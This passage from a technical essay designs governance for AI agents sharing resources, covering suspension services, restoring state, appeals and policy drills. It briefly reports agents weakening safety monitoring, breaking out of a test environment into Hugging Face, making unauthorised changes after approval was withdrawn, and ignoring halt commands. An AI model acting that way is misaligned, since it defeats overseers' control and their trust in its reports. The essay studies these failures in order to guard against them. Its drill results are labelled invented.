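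The penalty could fall on the principal instead. If a team could start only 20 agents a month, and that limit dropped by one for each false accusation, copying an agent would no longer avoid the penalty. This would discourage careless teams, but an attacker who has captured a team's agent doesn't care what happens to the team.

Clulow and Moore also set conditions for using self-sacrifice, and several of them don't hold for AI agents:

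- Honest nodes must share a common interest. This may be true within one company, but agents with separate principals often have competing interests.
- Two good nodes must be unlikely to accuse each other. Anthropic's experiment suggests that AI agents in conflict do this readily.
- There must be no conclusive proof that everyone can check. If the enforcement layer keeps a reliable log, the arbiter can use it and nobody has to make a sacrifice.

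Self-sacrifice was designed for networks where nobody in charge could be reached. In a company with a working enforcement layer and someone on call, it would punish the agent that reported the problem and bring little benefit.

### Servers that power each other off

The closest practice to peer revocation is in server clusters, groups of computers that can take over one another's work. When one server stops responding, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or only lost its connection to them. If a second server takes over the database while the first is still running, both may write to the same disk and corrupt the data. The second server therefore uses a remote power switch to turn off the first before taking over. Engineers call this STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head".

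If the network fails while two servers are still healthy, each may treat the other as crashed and send a command to switch it off. If both commands arrive, the whole service goes down. If the servers restart automatically while the network is still broken, they may switch each other off again.

The usual protection is a majority rule, under which servers may switch off others only if they can contact more than half of the cluster, counting themselves. Two separate groups can never both have a majority, so they cannot switch each other off. If a cluster of five splits into groups of three and two, for example, only the group of three can switch off the other. A cluster of two servers needs either a third machine to cast a deciding vote or a short delay on one server so that the other always acts first.

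This practice shows that one machine can safely shut down another under a narrow rule, but it differs from peer revocation. One owner sets up the whole cluster and authorises the shutdowns in advance. The trigger is a loss of contact, which doesn't require judging whether the other machine is malicious. The majority rule also depends on the servers being honest, so it wouldn't stop a compromised majority from shutting down the rest.

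An agent can usually take over another's work without revoking its access, because leases and fencing tokens already keep an agent that has stopped responding from writing after another has replaced it.

### Security agents that collide

Security teams may want to let their own agents suspend others, but many teams will soon have several of these agents, which could get in each other's way. In *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be 'Very Ugly'* (Alspach, 2026), James Robinson, head of security at the software company Netskope, describes six agents responding to one suspicious email and all contacting the same analyst. He suggests that each agent should check whether another has already claimed the incident.

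If agents can suspend each other, a collision could disable them both as well as confuse an analyst. Suppose one security agent starts copying the memory of a compromised server to preserve evidence. A second agent detects a program copying large amounts of sensitive data and suspends it. The first agent, or a copy of it, treats the suspension as part of the attack and suspends the second. Both agents have followed reasonable rules, but neither can now act against the real attacker.

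Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach that the systems that coordinate human analysts can also determine which agent leads. Khiro Mishra of the security company Shieldient recommends giving each agent a narrower job. Doing both would make sense, with one agent owning each incident and only one service able to suspend anything. Sidhu and Mishra are offering predictions and advice, and the article doesn't report an actual collision.

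### A narrow exception for security

The arguments support a general ban on peer revocation. An agent should be free to report a threat, request a pause and stop dealing with a peer it distrusts, but its report alone should not remove anyone's access. To allow fast action, the principals can authorise a separate security service to suspend agents. The service acts on the resource owners' authority, so its suspensions are not peer revocation as defined here, though they raise some of the same dangers. This exception should meet five conditions.

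| Condition | Example for the orders database |
|---|---|
| Separate service | It runs on its own machine, has no other task and doesn't use credentials that A or B can reach |
| Narrow trigger | An agent sends more than 100 megabytes of customer data to an unapproved address within a minute |
| Suspension that expires | The agent loses access for 30 minutes, and the service can't renew the suspension itself |
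| No power over its overseers | It can't suspend the arbiter, the log, the on-call engineers or the software that monitors it |
| Prompt human review | An engineer gets the evidence immediately, and a deputy gets it after five minutes |

Some products already separate the security service from the agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA's Sentry hardware design monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area. This is a suitable trigger because software can check whether an agent has crossed a boundary without guessing its motives.

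The base rate of compromised agents determines how narrow a trigger has to be. If 10 of 10,000 agents are compromised, about half of the suspensions would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and about nine in ten at 0.01%. Narrow triggers also keep prompt review practical. At six minutes per case, reviewing the original detector's 109 alerts would take almost 11 hours. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce that to about 20 alerts and two hours of review.

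If nobody responds before the suspension expires, the agent should regain its access, except for the permission that triggered the suspension. In this example, it could use the orders table again but could not send data outside the company until a person had reviewed the case.

The service must have no power over its overseers, because a faulty or compromised service could otherwise remove the people and software able to correct it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The principals should also cap suspensions, for example at 20 an hour, so that an attacker who captured the service couldn't stop all 10,000 agents at once. A real attack might involve more than 20 agents, so the on-call engineer needs a quick way to raise the cap.

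In the emergency that opened this section, B would report what it had seen, and the service would check A's outgoing traffic. If A had sent 100 megabytes of customer data to an unapproved address, the service would suspend A at once. At 50 megabytes per second, A would reach that limit in two seconds, so the exception would be about as fast as letting B revoke A's access. If the traffic was normal, A would continue its migration while an engineer read B's report.

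## Restoring access, hearing appeals and testing the policy

Once an arbiter has decided a dispute, at least one agent has to return to a resource that may have changed while the agent waited. Restoring the agent's saved state exactly doesn't make its return safe. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a code repository, scans the files and records that they are clean. If someone then restores an earlier, infected copy of the files but keeps the agent's memory, the agent may release that copy as verified.

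### Comparing the resource with the record

Before any agent resumes, the enforcement layer should compare the resource with the snapshot from the pause and match every difference to a logged action. If a difference has no matching action, something is changing the resource without being logged, and the agents should stay paused until someone finds the source.

Actions whose outcome the agent never learned are the hardest to check. If an agent sends a $1,200 payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 tasks with this kind of fault. The models completed 83.5% of runs without the fault, but recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Commercial models showed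 a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, can prevent duplicates. With keys, agents recovered in every run of two payment tasks, up from 40% of runs in one and 65% in the other. But half of the 12 tasks used services with no protection against duplicates, so the keys made no difference there.

Checking for the payment before retrying helps, but it isn't conclusive. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first request may still be on its way. The agent should wait until the service confirms that the request has finished or failed, or pass the question to a person.

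### Undoing part of the work

Restoring a backup reverses an agent's changes, but it also erases what everyone else has done since. A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one and leaves other people's changes alone. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* uses a travel booking to explain the idea. With some invented numbers, it works like this:

1. A flight has ten free seats. An agent books one for $300, leaving nine.
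2. Another customer books two seats, leaving seven.
3. The agent can't find a hotel, so its user cancels the trip.
4. Restoring the saved count of ten would put the other customer's two seats back on sale.
5. A compensating transaction cancels only the agent's booking, leaving eight free seats. If the airline keeps a $50 fee, the user gets $250 back.

The user should decide whether to cancel, since they might accept a different hotel. A cancellation can fail halfway, so each step should be safe to repeat. The log should show both the booking and the cancellation, because an arbiter may need to know that the booking happened. *Mnemosyne* (2026) goes further and forbids repairs that delete or hide the evidence that triggered them.

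Ordinary software can undo an agent's actions more reliably than the agent can. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a program that logs each action, pairs it with an action that reverses it, and runs the reversals when a task fails. In their hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the first two had to be cancelled. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three runs on their own, even with instructions on how to recover, and succeeded in two of three with the program. With GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs. The samples are tiny, but the failures are a good reason to test the undo steps before relying on them.

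The program also assumes that an action with no known opposite has no side effects. A policy for shared systems should assume that such an action does have side effects and hold it for approval. An agent can't unsend a mistaken email, for example, and can only send a correction. Undoing one agent's work can also break another's if the second agent has already built on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists coordinating such reversals as an open problem.

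### Telling the losing side

The enforcement layer should send the ruling to the losing agent and its principal at the same time. The principal also needs the reasons, the evidence and the appeal deadline. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses decisions by government agencies, says that explanations should give the actual reasons rather than a later justification written to discourage appeals. It also suggests telling people what further evidence would strengthen their case.

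If the ruling revokes an agent's authority to deal with outsiders, those outsiders need to know too. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a principal can remain bound under common law by a deal its agent makes after revocation if the other side acted in good faith and hadn't heard about the revocation.

### A new plan and new permissions

An agent shouldn't resume the plan it made before the dispute, because the facts may have changed, approvals may have lapsed, and the ruling may forbid some of the steps. It needs to revise the plan as well as acknowledge what changed. In an example from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a user gives an agent a new starting point while the agent is comparing walking and driving times. An agent that fails this task leaves the old starting point in the route planner, even if it acknowledges the message, and reports times for the wrong journey.

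The agent doesn't have to start again. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes keeping a result if nothing the agent read to produce it has changed. The latest saved version isn't always the right one to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a document with an approved version and a later edit that failed a check. The agent should go back to the approved version if the approval still applies.

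The enforcement layer should cancel the old permissions and any commands still waiting under them. It should issue new permissions that cover only the remaining work and expire soon after that work is due to finish. Agents need help getting back to authorised work. In 42 of Santos-Grueiro's test cases, an agent could do so by, for example, refreshing an outdated fact or waiting for a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 30 of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen2.5-7B in nine. Agents would probably succeed more often if the ruling listed the missing conditions.

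An agent can return from an honest conflict as soon as the resource is free, but after misconduct or an attack it should return only when someone has shown that the fault is gone. Aviation regulators work this way. Perez explains that when US regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019, they set no return date and let each aircraft fly again only after the required repairs. By contrast, none of the 40 AI governance instruments in Perez's survey fully explains when a stopped system may resume.

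### Appeals

A principal should be able to appeal if their agent lost access or work, or if their own work is at risk because the arbiter let another agent return. Reasonable grounds are that the log contradicts a fact the arbiter relied on, that the arbiter applied the wrong rule or had a stake in the result, that a milder response would have been enough, or that there is new evidence.

A suspension based only on accumulated suspicion needs particular scrutiny. *Right-to-Act* (2026) considers a system that would disable a user's account because of repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse and a high confidence score. These signals could all come from the same mistake. The paper's alternatives are to defer the decision, pass it to a person or ask for more information.

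An appeal against a 30-minute suspension is useless if nobody hears it for a day, so the deadline should depend on how quickly the harm builds up. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear it. These times would suit a company with staff on call:

| Decision | First hearing | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Within 10 minutes | The suspension stays in force |
| Revocation | Within one working day | Nobody deletes the agent's memory or unfinished work |
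| Lost turn or small delay | At the next weekly review | The ruling stands |

An appeal shouldn't lift a suspension automatically, because an attacker would then appeal every time. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses platforms that exclude certified agents, accepts suspension before a full review if the risk is immediate and severe. If the risk is disputed or fixable, it recommends notice, a chance to fix the problem and an appeal.

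When a suspension proves wrong, the agent should get back its access and its place in the queue, and the enforcement layer should remove the suspension from any record that affects the agent's priority. The team that runs the resource should help repair unfinished work. When two or more companies are involved, their agreement should also specify who pays for the delay. None of this requires punishing whoever ordered the suspension, who may have acted sensibly on the evidence available.

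A successful appeal should also prevent a new suspension on the same evidence. Perez describes how a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling in 2010, and the government replaced it with one that had the same effect. Permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### Whether an agent may object for itself

There is good reason to let an agent object to a ruling, because it often detects that the ruling is based on a mistake before its principal does, and the principal may be asleep. But an attacker who controls the agent could also object, and a team with many agents could file more objections than the people hearing appeals can handle.

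A sensible compromise is to follow Stone's rule for paid transactions, under which the agent can flag a problem but only its principal can appeal. The agent's objection should cite the log, and filing it should alert the principal and block deletion of the evidence.

The case for letting agents object is stronger if AI systems could have rights of their own. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) assumes that some could, but still proposes immediate quarantine after serious harm, followed by a trial in which a representative speaks for the AI. It also observes that a temporary suspension is equivalent to deletion if it becomes permanent.

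### Testing the policy before relying on it

Testers should use a copy of the system with invented customer data, separate credentials and no connection to real email or payment services. The copy needs strong isolation, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had started in a test environment.

| Drill | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Staged conflict | Give an agent a task that needs a server already in use | It reports the conflict and waits, and both tasks finish |
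| False accusation | Have one agent report a data theft that never happened | The security service checks the traffic and suspends nobody |
| Silent arbiter | Tell the on-call engineer and the deputy not to answer | The default takes effect on time |
| Ignored halt | Run a scripted agent that keeps sending commands | The enforcement layer blocks them and stops the agent's helpers |

Each staged conflict needs a matching run in which the resource is free, as in Xie and colleagues' ClashBench cases, to rule out tasks that the agent can't do even without a conflict. Zhang and Liu add that tests should include cases where continuing is the only correct choice, since a system that always stops would pass every test where stopping is correct.

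Testers should check the log as well as the final result. In three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before agents made changes. Four models made the unauthorised change in all 12 runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave every run full marks.

Drills should also test whether people understand the alerts they receive. Perez reports that in 2014, operators at DuPont's La Porte plant saw high-pressure alarms but attributed them to a familiar fault. A gas release then killed four workers.

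### Measuring the results

The following results are invented. Each of the eight drills includes a conflict over a resource, and the policy requires ten records as evidence for each drill.

| Drill | Reported before any interference | Detection to freeze | Suspension | Records saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lock | Yes | 2 seconds | None | 10 |
| Full disk | No | 14 seconds | None | 7 |
| Server restart | Yes | 3 seconds | None | 10 |
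| False accusation 1 | Yes | 4 seconds | Unjustified | 9 |
| False accusation 2 | Yes | 5 seconds | None | 10 |
| Staged data theft | No | 2 seconds | Justified | 8 |
| Silent arbiter | Yes | 3 seconds | None | 10 |
| Ignored halt | No | 40 seconds | Justified | 6 |

Five measures summarise them:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early reporting | Conflicts reported before any interference ÷ all conflicts | 5 ÷ 8 = 63% |
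| Time to freeze | Time of freeze − time of detection | Median 3.5 seconds, longest 40 |
| Wrongful suspension rate | Unjustified suspensions ÷ all suspensions | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| Missed suspension rate | Agents wrongly left active ÷ agents that needed suspending | 0 ÷ 2 = 0% |
| Completeness of evidence | Required records saved ÷ records required | 70 ÷ 80 = 88% |

The median time to freeze looks excellent, but the 40-second case matters more because an agent was ignoring a halt. Testers should measure up to the last change the resource accepts, since a job may keep running after the freeze command. Fixing the ignored halt should come first because that case also produced the worst evidence.

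The missed suspension rate should be reported alongside the wrongful suspension rate, because a team could reach zero wrongful suspensions by never suspending any agent. Three suspensions are also far too few to estimate a rate reliably. If one of the three was unjustified, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 79%.

### The orders database from 14:10 to 14:53

In this version of the example, the security notice leaves it unclear whether agent B's upgrade is urgent, and the upgrade takes ten minutes.

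| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:10 | B asks to restart the server. The enforcement layer detects agent A's migration, holds the restart, tells both agents and calls the on-call engineer. A has finished 10 of 40 batches and continues. |
| 14:11 | An AI judge considers the notice twice and gives two different answers. |
| 14:12 | The layer sends the engineer the case file. |
| 14:15 | The engineer hasn't answered, so the layer calls the deputy. |
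| 14:16 | The deputy rules that B goes first and that B may not interrupt the server again until A finishes. The layer sends the ruling and reasons to both agents and both teams, and starts copying evidence. |
| 14:17 | A finishes its 17th batch and pauses. The layer takes a snapshot with 1.7 million rows converted, ends A's lease and allows B one restart. B starts the upgrade. |
| 14:27 | The server is running again. B confirms that the patch is in place and moves on to its next task. |
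| 14:28 | The layer counts 1.7 million converted rows, which matches the snapshot, so nobody has to undo anything. |
| 14:29 | A rereads the table and finds that the upgraded server rejects one of its planned commands. It makes a new plan for the remaining 23 batches. |
| 14:30 | A receives a new lease, a higher fencing token and permission to fill the new columns until 15:00. It resumes with batch 18. |
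| 14:53 | A finishes the last batch, and the layer ends its permission. Deleting the old columns will need separate approval. |

The migration finishes 13 minutes late. If the deputy hadn't answered either, the default would have paused A at 14:20, three minutes after the ruling did.
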